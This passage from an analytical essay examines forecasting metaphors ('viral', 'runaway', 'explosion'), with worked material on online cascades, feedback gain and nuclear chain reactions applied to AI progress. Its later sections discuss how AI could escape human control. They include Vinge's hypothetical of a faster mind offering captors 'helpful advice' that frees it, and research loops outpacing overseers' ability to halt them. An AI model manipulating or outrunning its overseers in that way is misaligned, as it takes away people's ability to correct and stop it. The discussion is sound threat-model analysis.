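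Some metaphors no longer transfer any relations. *The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) proposed that readers understand a new metaphor by comparison and a conventional one by putting the target into a category. "Science is a glacier", an example from *Metaphor Comprehension*, is new to most readers because "glacier" has no established figurative sense. They have to think about ice spreading over land, and may conclude that science moves slowly but steadily. If enough people used the word this way, "glacier" could come to name anything slow and steady, and later readers would not need to think about ice. Bowdle and Gentner reported three experiments in support of this shift. Other psychologists have found that a metaphor's aptness predicts people's responses better than its conventionality, so the cause of the shift remains in dispute. A reader who puts "explosion" into the category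 of rapid increases gets only a prediction about speed, even if the writer meant a fuller comparison with a detonation.

### Making the concept exact

Carnap's name for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that does its work was explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his four requirements, all of which are matters of degree:

- **Exactness.** The new concept should be more precise than the old one, and where possible belong to a clear and exact framework.
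- **Similarity.** It should preserve the uses that the explication is meant to serve, although it need not apply to exactly the same things.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should be useful in theories, for example in stating laws.
- **Simplicity.** Among concepts that do equally well on the other requirements, the simplest is best.

"Warm" is an inexact concept. "Warmer than" allows comparisons, and temperature in degrees allows measurement and scientific laws. Making a concept more useful can also make it less similar to the everyday one. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful for research.

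Peter Strawson objected that someone who replaces a concept in this way has changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many traditional problems result from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once people state them exactly. Strawson's objection has some force for forecasts. A forecaster could define an "intelligence explosion" as a 10 per cent rise in a benchmark score within a year, which is exact and simple but preserves almost nothing that people wanted to know about. Carnap's similarity requirement rules out that definition but allows several others, since an inexact concept can have more than one good explication and no single correct one.

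### Six questions and two checks

The following six questions combine these ideas. None of the authors above proposed them as a test, and nobody has measured how closely people agree on the answers.

1. **Which quantity changes?** "Intelligence" and "popularity" each cover many quantities, which can move at different rates.
2. **Which relations carry over from the source?** The answer should also list familiar features of the source that the author does not mean.
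3. **What number or curve shape marks success?** "Very fast" does not, but a doubling time of three months does.
4. **By when?** Without a date, no observation can refute a claim that something will happen.
5. **Which rival account predicts otherwise?** The linear, exponential and hyperbolic quantities described earlier all reached 2 after five years, so a reading of 2 in that year could not favour any of them.
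6. **What observation would count against it?** The author should be able to describe one in advance.

A metaphor carries a testable claim to the extent that its author can answer these questions before the event. Answers to the first, third and fourth are enough to make a forecast that a judge can score. Answers to the second and fifth connect the forecast to the metaphor, which is necessary because a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the comparison. A claim without these answers may still be true, but nobody can use evidence to find out.

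The substitution check, which helps with the second question, is to replace the figurative word and any related imagery with a meaningless label such as "blick" and see whether the prediction still follows from what remains. "AI progress will explode, so regulators will have no time to react" becomes "AI progress will blick, so regulators will have no time to react". The conclusion no longer follows, because "explode" supplied the reason. It may still be right, but its author has to state the relation that supports it. A forecaster might instead write that AI capability will begin an explosion in January 2030, in which the first doubling takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before. If "explosion" becomes "blick", she is still predicting that the second doubling will finish by July 2031.

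That forecast passes the substitution check but isn't ready to score, because "AI capability" has no agreed unit. Forecasters and decision analysts check for this problem by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen, and asking whether she could answer the question without clarification. She could see every machine in July 2031 and would still have to ask which measure of capability should have doubled. Similarly, Martin, Hofman and colleagues argue in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* that the well-studied question of how predictable success is in social systems remains unanswered partly because researchers have not adequately specified it.

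The clairvoyant check has the opposite weakness. "The best score on this benchmark will exceed 90 per cent by the end of 2031" passes it easily, but slow, steady progress could also produce such a score, so it would provide little evidence about an explosion.

### A worked example: content that "goes viral"

The phrase "goes viral" is borrowed from epidemics, and researchers have tested it on very large data sets. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, take it to mean that something quickly became popular by passing from person to person. Only the person-to-person spread is specific to epidemics, since a broadcast can also reach a huge audience quickly, as when more than 100 million people watch the Super Bowl.

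The claim that popular content on Twitter, now called X, usually became popular by going viral can be tested by counting the people who post an item, whom the researchers call its adopters, and tracing how it reached them. If the claim is right, popular items spread over many generations, as a virus does, with each adopter getting the item from another and passing it to a few more. A large set of popular items that spread mainly by broadcasting, in which one account with a large audience reaches most of the adopters directly, would count against the claim. The researchers could look for such items without waiting for a future date, because they could examine what had already happened within a fixed period.

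Diffusion researchers had long relied on adoption curves, which show the total number of adopters over time. They often took an S-shaped curve, with rapid growth followed by levelling off, as evidence of contagion, but advertising can produce the same shape. Goel and colleagues compared cascades, each consisting of one independent post of an item and all the adoptions that descend from it, so one item can start several cascades. In a random sample of cascades across the range from broadcast to viral, the adoption curve of the least viral was almost indistinguishable from that of the most viral. Speed did not distinguish them either.

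An earlier study, *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012), therefore traced who got an item from whom in seven online settings. It used the term "seed" for a person who adopted an item without any earlier influence in the data. The researchers could observe directly who had influenced whom in three settings. In the other four, they inferred it from the order of adoptions and from who was connected to whom.

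| What people adopted | Adoptions, approx. | Cascades with a seed only | Mean cascade size | Adoptions at most one step from a seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness, a charity campaign | 59,000 | 89% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Zync, for watching videos together | 374,000 | 73% | 1.4 | 96% |
| The Secretary Game, an online game | 2,900 | 94% | 1.2 | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 95% | 1.2 | 98% |
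| Videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 96% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Friend Sense, a Facebook application | 2,500 | 84% | 1.4 | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice, paid internet calls | 1.8 million | 92% | 1.2 | 94% |

The many tiny cascades are consistent with the epidemic analogy. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans hundreds or thousands of times, usually infecting one person or a few, but the 1918 pandemic alone is thought to have infected more than 500 million. If online content spread the same way, a few enormous cascades would contain most of the adoptions. Goel, Watts and Goldstein found instead that cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10 per cent of adoptions in every setting. The four largest cascades, all on Twitter, spread only a few steps from the first user, and in two of them almost everyone got the item from a single user with a very large following.

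But a very rare event might not appear even among a few million adoptions. The 2016 study covered about a billion cascades on Twitter, each started by a link to a news story, video, picture or petition posted between July 2011 and June 2012. About one in 4,000 reached 100 adopters, which left 219,855 to study in detail.

Goel and colleagues defined the structural virality of a cascade as the average distance between two of its members, counting each step from one adopter to the next as 1. For a cascade of *n* people, this is the sum of the distances over all ordered pairs, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Suppose 100 people adopt an item. If 99 of them get it directly from the first, the cascade is a pure broadcast. Any two of the 99 are two steps apart, and the average over all pairs is 1.98. If each person passes it to exactly one other, the cascade is a chain, and the average is about 33.7. A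 large pure broadcast scores about 2 whatever its size, while a branching cascade scores higher as it adds generations.

Structural virality was low. Among pictures and videos, the median stayed below 3 even for cascades of 10,000 or more. Petitions had medians between 7 and 8, perhaps because they had fewer large channels to publicize them. For news stories, the median rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 to just under 8 in the largest, which had about 3,000 reposts. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and practically zero for pictures and videos. Individual cascades varied greatly, and some large ones branched over many generations, but popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest broadcast.

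#### Which part of the analogy held

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. In the simplest models, an outbreak can grow into an epidemic if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Calling something a "viral hit" suggests a number above 1. Goel and colleagues simulated a contagion on a network of 25 million users, running a billion cascades for each setting of the model. Most accounts had few followers, and a handful had up to a million. The setting that best matched Twitter had a reproduction number of about 0.5. Content tended to die out at that setting, but some became popular because it reached an account with a great many followers. They concluded that the idea of a tipping point was largely irrelevant to these events.

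Content did spread from person to person, and an epidemiological model reproduced both the rarity of popular content and the weak relation between size and structure. Most popular content, however, lacked the sustained growth over many generations that makes an epidemic frightening. People with influenza in 1918 typically infected no more than a handful of others, so the pandemic became so large because it passed through many generations of infection. The model also produced less variety of structure than the data showed. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for studying recommender systems, later gave similar results with the same kind of contagion, which supports the calculation but adds no evidence about Twitter.

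Some things spread like epidemics. Goel, Watts and Goldstein mention an internet chain letter that appears to have passed through hundreds of generations over more than ten years, and email viruses, which copy themselves without anyone's consent. People usually choose whether to share a video, which may be why the analogy fails for videos. A campaign can influence that choice by making refusal awkward. Participants in the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge posted a video and nominated particular people to do the same. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) includes the challenge among 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and finds that people are more likely to join when the social penalty for staying out is higher. The study selected its cases for their size, so it can't show how common such large cascades are.

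The evidence against viral growth depends on working out who got an item from whom. Goel and colleagues estimated that they had identified the right source in about 95 per cent of cases. But DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, argue that nobody can validate such reconstructions, because data on the true paths are generally missing. When they reconstructed more than 40,000 cascades of true and false news under different assumptions, the shapes of the cascades changed drastically. They also object to the assumption that users repost only what they see from accounts they follow. Goel and colleagues' 2016 method counted a user who found a video through a search as a new seed, so it could have split some long chains into short ones.

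This objection is more serious for today's platforms than for Twitter in 2011, because at least half of the posts in X's "For You" feed now come from accounts the user doesn't follow. When several contacts had posted an item earlier, the 2012 Goel study credited the earliest, which tends to make cascades shallower, while the 2016 Goel study credited the most recent, which tends to make them deeper. Both found that most adoptions happened close to a seed, and this was also true in the three 2012 settings where the source of an adoption didn't have to be guessed.

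Evidence from elsewhere varies in quality. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) finds that on Weibo, a Chinese platform, median structural virality rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 as cascades grow towards a size of 3,000, but it finds a clear positive relation between popularity and virality for scientific papers. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports a median of 1.33 for tweets about the Irish abortion referendum and interprets this as broadcasting. But any cascade of three people scores 1.33, so the figure mainly reflects how small the cascades were.

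By Carnap's requirements, structural virality is exact, fairly simple and already fruitful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses it to describe how posts spread on X. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) proposes a different measure that takes account of where the cascade started, and Carnap would not have objected to keeping both. Structural virality does less well on his requirement of similarity to the ordinary meaning, because it ignores popularity and speed, which are all that many people mean by "viral". A musician who says that her song went viral, meaning that millions heard it within a week, may be right even if they all heard it from one celebrity. But a company that plans to give its product to a few people and wait for it to spread like an epidemic is relying on people passing it on to one another. Goel, Watts and Goldstein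 call that strategy unrealistic and recommend starting with many people and getting slightly more sharing from each.

### Whether vague metaphors deserve more patience

A scientist might object that the six questions would have stopped useful inquiries before they began. Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argued that some metaphors, which he called theory-constitutive, help develop the theories of mature sciences. Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) explain that these metaphors express explanatory claims that nobody can yet conceive in any other way. Boyd's examples included psychologists' descriptions of thought as information processing in a kind of computer. In his view, the vagueness of such a metaphor is useful because it leaves room for discovery. The metaphor can refer to a real process before anyone can define it, and it helps scientists fit their language to the causal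 structure of the world.

In *Metaphor in science* (1979), Thomas Kuhn replied to Boyd that he would have started from the same works, including Black's paper on metaphor and the causal theory of reference. On that theory, a word can refer to something through its causal connection with it, even if speakers can't describe it correctly. Kuhn agreed that metaphors matter to science and that models like Bohr's remain important after their first use. But he thought the causal theory worked only for proper names, not for scientific terms in general, and he doubted that the world comes already divided into kinds for language to match. If Boyd is right, "intelligence explosion" may already refer to a process that researchers will define later, whereas on Kuhn's view their definition would help determine what counts as one. Neither view gives a judge a way to decide today whether a claim that uses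 the phrase is true.

The history of "viral" supports part of the objection. Researchers got their models from the epidemic analogy, as well as the question they later used structural virality to answer. In 1969, Frank Bass published a contagion model of how people adopt new products. If someone had demanded a definition then, the obvious choice would have been the S-shaped curve, which both contagion and advertising can produce. Carnap also allowed for such cases, since he thought a concept could stay inexact until someone needed more precision.

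That need arises as soon as someone attaches a probability to a forecast, or wants to spend money or change a law because of it. A researcher who uses the metaphor to look for a definition can reasonably leave the third and fourth questions open for years, if she says which neutral features she is investigating. She may even make exact predictions while the central idea stays obscure. Nobody could explain what an electron's orbit literally was, but Bohr's model gave the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and physicists could see that it failed for helium.

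Researchers can also keep investigating a metaphor while having little confidence in it. Between Bass's model and the 2012 study, marketing researchers fitted contagion models to many adoption curves. The good fits justified further investigation, but they didn't favor contagion over advertising as the explanation until someone could trace who had got what from whom.

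## Runaway growth as self-feeding and as out of control

A forecaster who predicts "runaway" AI progress may mean that it will feed itself, with each improvement helping to cause the next, or that nobody will be able to control it, like a truck whose brakes have failed on a hill. Different evidence bears on each claim. Progress would not be feeding itself if AI systems contributed nothing to AI research, even if governments could do nothing to control it. A government-ordered pause that held would show that progress was not out of control, even if AI systems had been doing much of the research. The dictionary sense of "runaway" in "runaway inflation" includes speed and loss of control but not self-feeding.

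### Where the word has been used

Engineers say that a steam engine runs away when it loses its load and keeps speeding up because nothing reduces the flow of steam. The usual safeguard is a governor, which narrows the steam valve when the engine turns too fast and widens it when it turns too slowly. A runaway engine is out of control, but its growth in speed is not self-feeding, because turning faster does not produce more steam.

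In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) applied the word to living systems. He wrote that populations and arms races would go into exponential "runaway" if nothing corrected them, but that governing loops usually hold them steady. In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* he quotes Alfred Russel Wallace, who compared natural selection to a steam engine that corrects irregularities "almost before they become evident". Runaway in Bateson's sense requires both growth that feeds itself and the failure of whatever was holding it back.

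Bateson drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that the field had focused on loops that counteract a change and neglected those that amplify it. In one of his examples, water freezes in a small crack in a rock and widens it, so the crack holds more water the next time. He called such loops "deviation-amplifying" rather than runaway, and his definition does not involve control.

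In 1930, R. A. Fisher described a runaway process in sexual selection. If females prefer males with long tails, their offspring tend to inherit both the tails and the preference, and the two then reinforce each other until long tails kill too many males. In a runaway greenhouse effect, a warming planet's water evaporates and the vapour traps so much heat that the warming continues until the oceans are gone, as may have happened on Venus. Nobody controlled either process to begin with, so "runaway" can't mean here that the process escaped control.

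### Feedback gain

The feedback gain, *f*, is the share of a change that a loop returns as further change on the next round. If *f* is 0.5, a change of 1 causes a further change of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, the same sequence as for the imaginary machines that satisfied Good's premises but never became twice as good as the first.

In general, the total is *T* = 1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …. Multiplying every term by *f* gives the same sum without its first term, so *fT* = *T* − 1 and *T* = 1/(1 − *f*). A gain of *f* = 0.5 doubles the initial push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The formula fails when *f* is 1 or more, because the sum then has no finite value.

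| Feedback gain | Total after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

If every round takes the same time, a gain of exactly 1 produces linear growth, because each round adds the same amount. A constant gain of 1.1 produces exponential growth, because each round adds 10 per cent more than the round before. Growth can outpace every exponential curve only if the gain rises without limit or the length of a round shrinks towards zero. So a loop can be runaway in the self-feeding sense without having a finite-time singularity.

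Early growth does not reliably show whether a loop is above or below the threshold. After ten rounds, a gain of 0.99 turns a push of 1 into 10.5, and a gain of 1.01 turns it into 11.6. The loop with a gain of 0.99 will level off at 100, while the other will keep growing for as long as its gain lasts.

The terminology varies. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback in the earth sciences, calls *f* the "feedback factor" and reserves "gain" for the total, 1/(1 − *f*). Roe also shows that when loops combine, their values of *f* add. Suppose one loop alone would multiply a push by 1.5 and another alone would double it. Their values of *f* are one third and one half, which add up to five sixths, so together they multiply the push by 6. Two loops with *f* values of 0.5 and 0.6 would each stop if they acted alone, but together they have an *f* of 1.1 and do not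 stop. Judging whether AI progress feeds itself strongly enough to run away therefore requires adding up the loops rather than dismissing them one at a time.

### Strong amplification that stops

The Earth's climate has strong positive feedback but is not running away. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. In the climate models that Roe reviews, these and other feedbacks have a combined *f* of about 0.65. They multiply the warming by almost three, so it stops at about 3.4°C.

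Skeptical Science, a website that answers common doubts about climate science, compares the cycle to reflections between two facing mirrors. The cycle goes on forever, but each step is smaller than the last, and after a few steps the increase is negligible. Roe remarks that people often wrongly assume that a positive feedback must run away.

Strong feedback still makes the outcome hard to predict. Roe gives *f* a standard deviation of 0.13. A value one standard deviation below the average implies 2.5°C of warming, and one standard deviation above implies 5.5°C, so an error on the high side changes the result more. If someone estimated the feedback gain of AI research at 0.9, give or take 0.1, the possible outcomes would range from a fivefold total to no limit at all.

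The sign of a feedback can also mislead, because it depends on what is counted as a feedback. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, includes the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates into space. Roe treats that heat loss as part of the system that the feedbacks act on. A stable climate therefore has a negative net feedback under the IPCC's convention, even when water vapour greatly amplifies its warming.

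Roe points out that when *f* does exceed 1, some other process must eventually stop the growth. An amplifier that receives its own output shrieks, but its power supply limits how loud it gets. Bateson warned that the limit can do damage. If only starvation limits a herd, the survivors are in poor condition, and they may overgraze the land so badly that it supports fewer animals afterwards.

### Another threshold at 1

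Economists who study AI also use a threshold of 1, but for a different quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that its growth rate would rise even if human labour and computing power stayed fixed. In their models, this happens if making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

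Suppose it raises the pace by only half a per cent. In these models progress still continues indefinitely, because researchers keep working and earlier improvements keep helping, whereas a loop with *f* = 0.5 would soon stop. Efficiency could then grow as the square of time, reaching 1, 4, 9 and 16 in successive years. The yearly gains get larger, but percentage growth slows from 300 per cent to 125 and then 78. A reader told that AI research is "below the threshold" therefore needs to know whether progress would stop or whether its percentage growth would just not speed up.

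Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to meet their condition. They put the actual figure at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, and they see signs that it has been increasing. If they are right, AI progress already feeds itself to some extent, but not enough to accelerate without more people or computers.

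*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates acceleration with the growth of the human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion in 1900 and another 40 to double again. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The paper adds that such acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve, since growth slows as it approaches a physical limit.

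### One without the other

Growth can feed itself and stay under control. Maruyama describes a business that invests, builds up capital and uses it to invest more. Income tax hardly matters while profits are small, but it takes more as they rise and eventually stabilizes the capital. Maruyama gives no figures, and a real tax might be too low to do this, but a government can then raise the rate. The growth still comes from the business's own capital, and the tax limits it as a governor limits an engine's speed.

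Conversely, a process can be out of control without feeding itself. When a truck's brakes fail on a hill, the driver loses control and gravity speeds the truck up, but gravity pulls no harder as the truck goes faster. Air resistance even makes each further gain in speed smaller.

AI could also escape control without improving itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors, and the prisoner would not need to become more intelligent in that time. The example is hypothetical and assumes that a faster mind would find a way out, but it shows that loss of control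 doesn't require a feedback loop.

### From self-feeding to out of control

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made both claims when he predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He argued that progress would feed itself because machines more intelligent than people could create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. Taken strictly, that would be faster than exponential growth.

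His argument that humans would lose control is separate. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. That comparison depends on a difference in intelligence, however it arose. It would apply equally to a single brilliant machine that never improved, but not to machines that improved one another and remained much less capable than people. Good himself had treated control as a separate matter when he added the condition that the machine be docile.

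Vinge's other reason is competition. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This would also be true of a useful technology that did not improve itself. Later in the essay he compares the change to an avalanche and says that people are free to set its initial conditions, which leaves some hope of control. His arguments are worth answering, but they don't depend on the exponential growth in his phrase.

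More recent writers often use "runaway" only for self-feeding growth. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could trigger a "runaway feedback loop". They explain that such systems would quickly develop more advanced AI, which would speed up the next advance, even without more computer chips. Their evidence concerns whether this loop could overcome diminishing returns to research. Replacing "runaway" with a meaningless word such as "blick" would not change the prediction, because it is already in their explanation. A reader who also concludes that nobody could stop the loop has taken that idea from the word "runaway".

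Descriptions of self-feeding growth can encourage readers to assume a loss of control as well. The title of hypernovelty's *The Runaway AI Train* makes them picture a vehicle that nobody can stop, before they have learned anything about feedback. Axios reports Anthropic's warning that AI will soon be able to advance itself "without human involvement". That sounds like a loss of control but need not be one, since a machine such as a dishwasher can run without human involvement and still be turned off.

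Readers can misinterpret published probabilities in the same way. Davidson and colleagues give a chance of about 50 per cent that improvements in software alone would sustain accelerating progress once AI had fully automated the work. Their estimate excludes "any human actions to slow AI progress", so it can't be the chance that people would try to stop the process and fail. They say the likelihood would be lower if they included regulation and other human bottlenecks.

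### When speed defeats control

A good reply to all this is that people need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If a loop completes many rounds in that time, the situation will have changed before they act. Suppose overseers need 30 days to halt a loop that doubles some capability every round. If a round takes 90 days, the capability rises by 26 per cent before they succeed, but if a round takes three days, it doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level.

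A correction can also go wrong because it comes late. Maruyama noted that a counteracting loop may produce stability or oscillation, depending partly on its time lag. Overseers who rely on month-old measurements may impose a restriction after the danger has passed and lift it just as the next danger begins.

The reply offers an argument for moving from "self-feeding" to "out of control", but its premise is speed rather than self-feeding. A loop with a gain of 0.9 and one-hour rounds levels off at ten times its starting size. It would come within 1 per cent of that limit in less than two days, so the whole rise could happen between weekly reviews. The human population fed its own growth for centuries, but slowly enough that many generations of rulers had time to consider it.

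The reply might be stated as a forecast that, by the end of 2030, at least one leading AI company will run a research loop that completes a round in less time than the company needs to detect a dangerous result and halt the loop. A round would begin when an AI system starts work on an improvement and end when the improved system starts work on the next. The company's records would show how long a round takes, and unannounced drills would show how long the company needs to detect a dangerous result and halt the loop. The forecast would be false if, throughout the period, every leading company could do both within a single round.

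One reason to doubt the forecast is that training an AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, and a company should be able to stop a process in less time. But they also find possible ways around this bottleneck. For instance, changes to the software that surrounds a trained model need no new training, so those rounds of improvement could be much shorter.

Even if the forecast came true, people would not necessarily lose control. Each round might bring only a tiny improvement, or overseers might respond to an early sign of trouble. Bateson observed that people breathe harder because carbon dioxide builds up, well before lack of oxygen harms them, and that a diver who learns to ignore the carbon dioxide runs a serious risk. A company could also require human approval before each new round, so no round could be shorter than the review. But it would have to keep that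 rule while a competitor had no such rule, and Vinge's argument about competition applies to that situation whether or not the growth is runaway.

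## Explosion as chain reaction

Overseers' ability to keep up with a self-feeding loop depends on how long each round takes, as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. Writers on AI have used this comparison since 1950. A chain reaction is a more useful source for the metaphor than a stick of dynamite, because physicists can calculate whether a chain reaction will grow and how fast.

### What carries over from a detonation

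A dynamite blast is sudden and destructive. It needs stored energy and a trigger, and it ends when the explosive runs out. It also has a threshold, because a shock weaker than the detonator's may not set it off. Writers on AI keep some of these six features and drop others.

The stored energy corresponds to software improvements that existing hardware would allow but nobody has found. Eth and Davidson think there may be a great many. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while in early 2025 developers were already training the largest AI systems with close to 10²⁶. If a brain can learn with a hundredth of the computing, better software might too. But nobody can calculate the potential of undiscovered software in the way that a chemist can calculate the energy in a stick of dynamite from its weight.

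Good's trigger for the explosion was the first ultraintelligent machine, and Eth and Davidson's is an AI system that can do all the work of AI research. In Burtsev's model (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026), self-amplification instead begins when the gains from feedback outweigh the growing difficulty of research, which need not happen at any particular level of capability.

Readers of Good may leave out exhaustion, but Burtsev keeps it, as do Eth and Davidson, because growth in their accounts slows as it nears a limit. Their equations do not include destruction. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that very rapid self-improvement would not be necessarily bad or inevitably good, since the result would depend on the AI's goals. Eth and Davidson worry about harm because progress could be fast enough to bring dangerous abilities before the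 world was ready for them.

Threshold and speed remain. Most writers on an intelligence explosion keep both, often without separating them.

### Turing's pile and Fermi's

Alan Turing (1950) was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a person can put an idea into a machine, which will respond and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor). In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to one produces less than one idea in reply on average. A few were "supercritical" and might turn the idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

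Turing's comparison is about the number of ideas, so a supercritical mind in his sense need not become any better at thinking. He also gave no interval between one idea and the next, so the comparison has a threshold but no speed. Nothing in the mind corresponds to the ruined pile, since having a theory does not wreck a mind. Turing said that this and another analogy were not convincing arguments, and called them "recitations tending to produce belief".

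Yudkowsky's example was a real pile, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team used it to start the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The pile's reproduction number, which physicists write as *k*, was the average number of new neutrons that one neutron led to. Adding uranium bricks raised *k* because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before escaping.

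Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept it below 1 while the team added the last layer. They then drew out a rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time the count would climb and "not level off". He had said in advance what would be measured, when it would change, and what result would prove him wrong. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown by a factor of about 16,000.

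At that point *k* was 1.0006. A quantity that multiplies by *k* each generation doubles after ln 2 ÷ ln *k* generations, which is about 1,155 when *k* is 1.0006. If a generation takes a tenth of a second on average, doubling takes about two minutes, as the team observed. If it takes a millisecond, doubling takes about one second.

The generations in Fermi's pile were long because a small minority of the neutrons arrived late. An atom releases most of its neutrons, called prompt neutrons, at the moment it splits. The other 0.6 per cent come later, when the fragments of the atom break down further. Prompt neutrons alone would have given the pile a *k* of 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out, so the pile could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky writes that if prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a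 second. That implies a generation of roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Fourteen doublings would then have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anyone to push a rod back in.

Saying that a process has passed the threshold is a separate claim from saying how fast it grows. A process with a reproduction number of 2 and a generation time of a year is much further above the threshold than Fermi's pile was, but it doubles only once a year. A forecaster who says that AI will "go critical" hasn't said whether people will have seconds or decades to respond.

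Yudkowsky used *k* to lay out three views of self-improving AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. This could happen, for example, if an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as he thinks it is for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work.

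In the "intelligence explosion", the AI resembles a pile with a prompt *k* far above 1, because it can rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. This view assumes both a high reproduction number and a short generation time, and a critic can accept one and reject the other. For instance, a critic might agree that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, but think that the important ones must wait for new factories.

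In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI. He also notes that an AI might find a way round an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out. He concedes that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so he hopes only for rougher answers, such as whether self-improving AI could pass the threshold at all.

### Counting software doublings

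Eth and Davidson try to estimate a threshold from data. They start with a simple model in which a fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers finish it in three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, which they also call a "fizzle".

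If each doubling instead needs only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second case because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

The number *r* is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" here includes anything that raises the output of AI systems on the same hardware, whether by making them more efficient or more capable. To double software once, researchers must multiply that total by 2 to the power 1/*r*, so each doubling takes that many times as much research as the one before. Since twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, each doubling takes half that many times as long as the one before.

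| *r* | Research needed, as a multiple of the previous doubling | Time needed, as a multiple of the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an *r* of 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

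An *r* of 1 already means exponential growth, as does the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues use. Software with an *r* below 1 keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate, whereas a pile with a *k* below 1 dies out. The word "fizzle", which suits a pile that dies out, is misleading for software that improves thirtyfold in a year.

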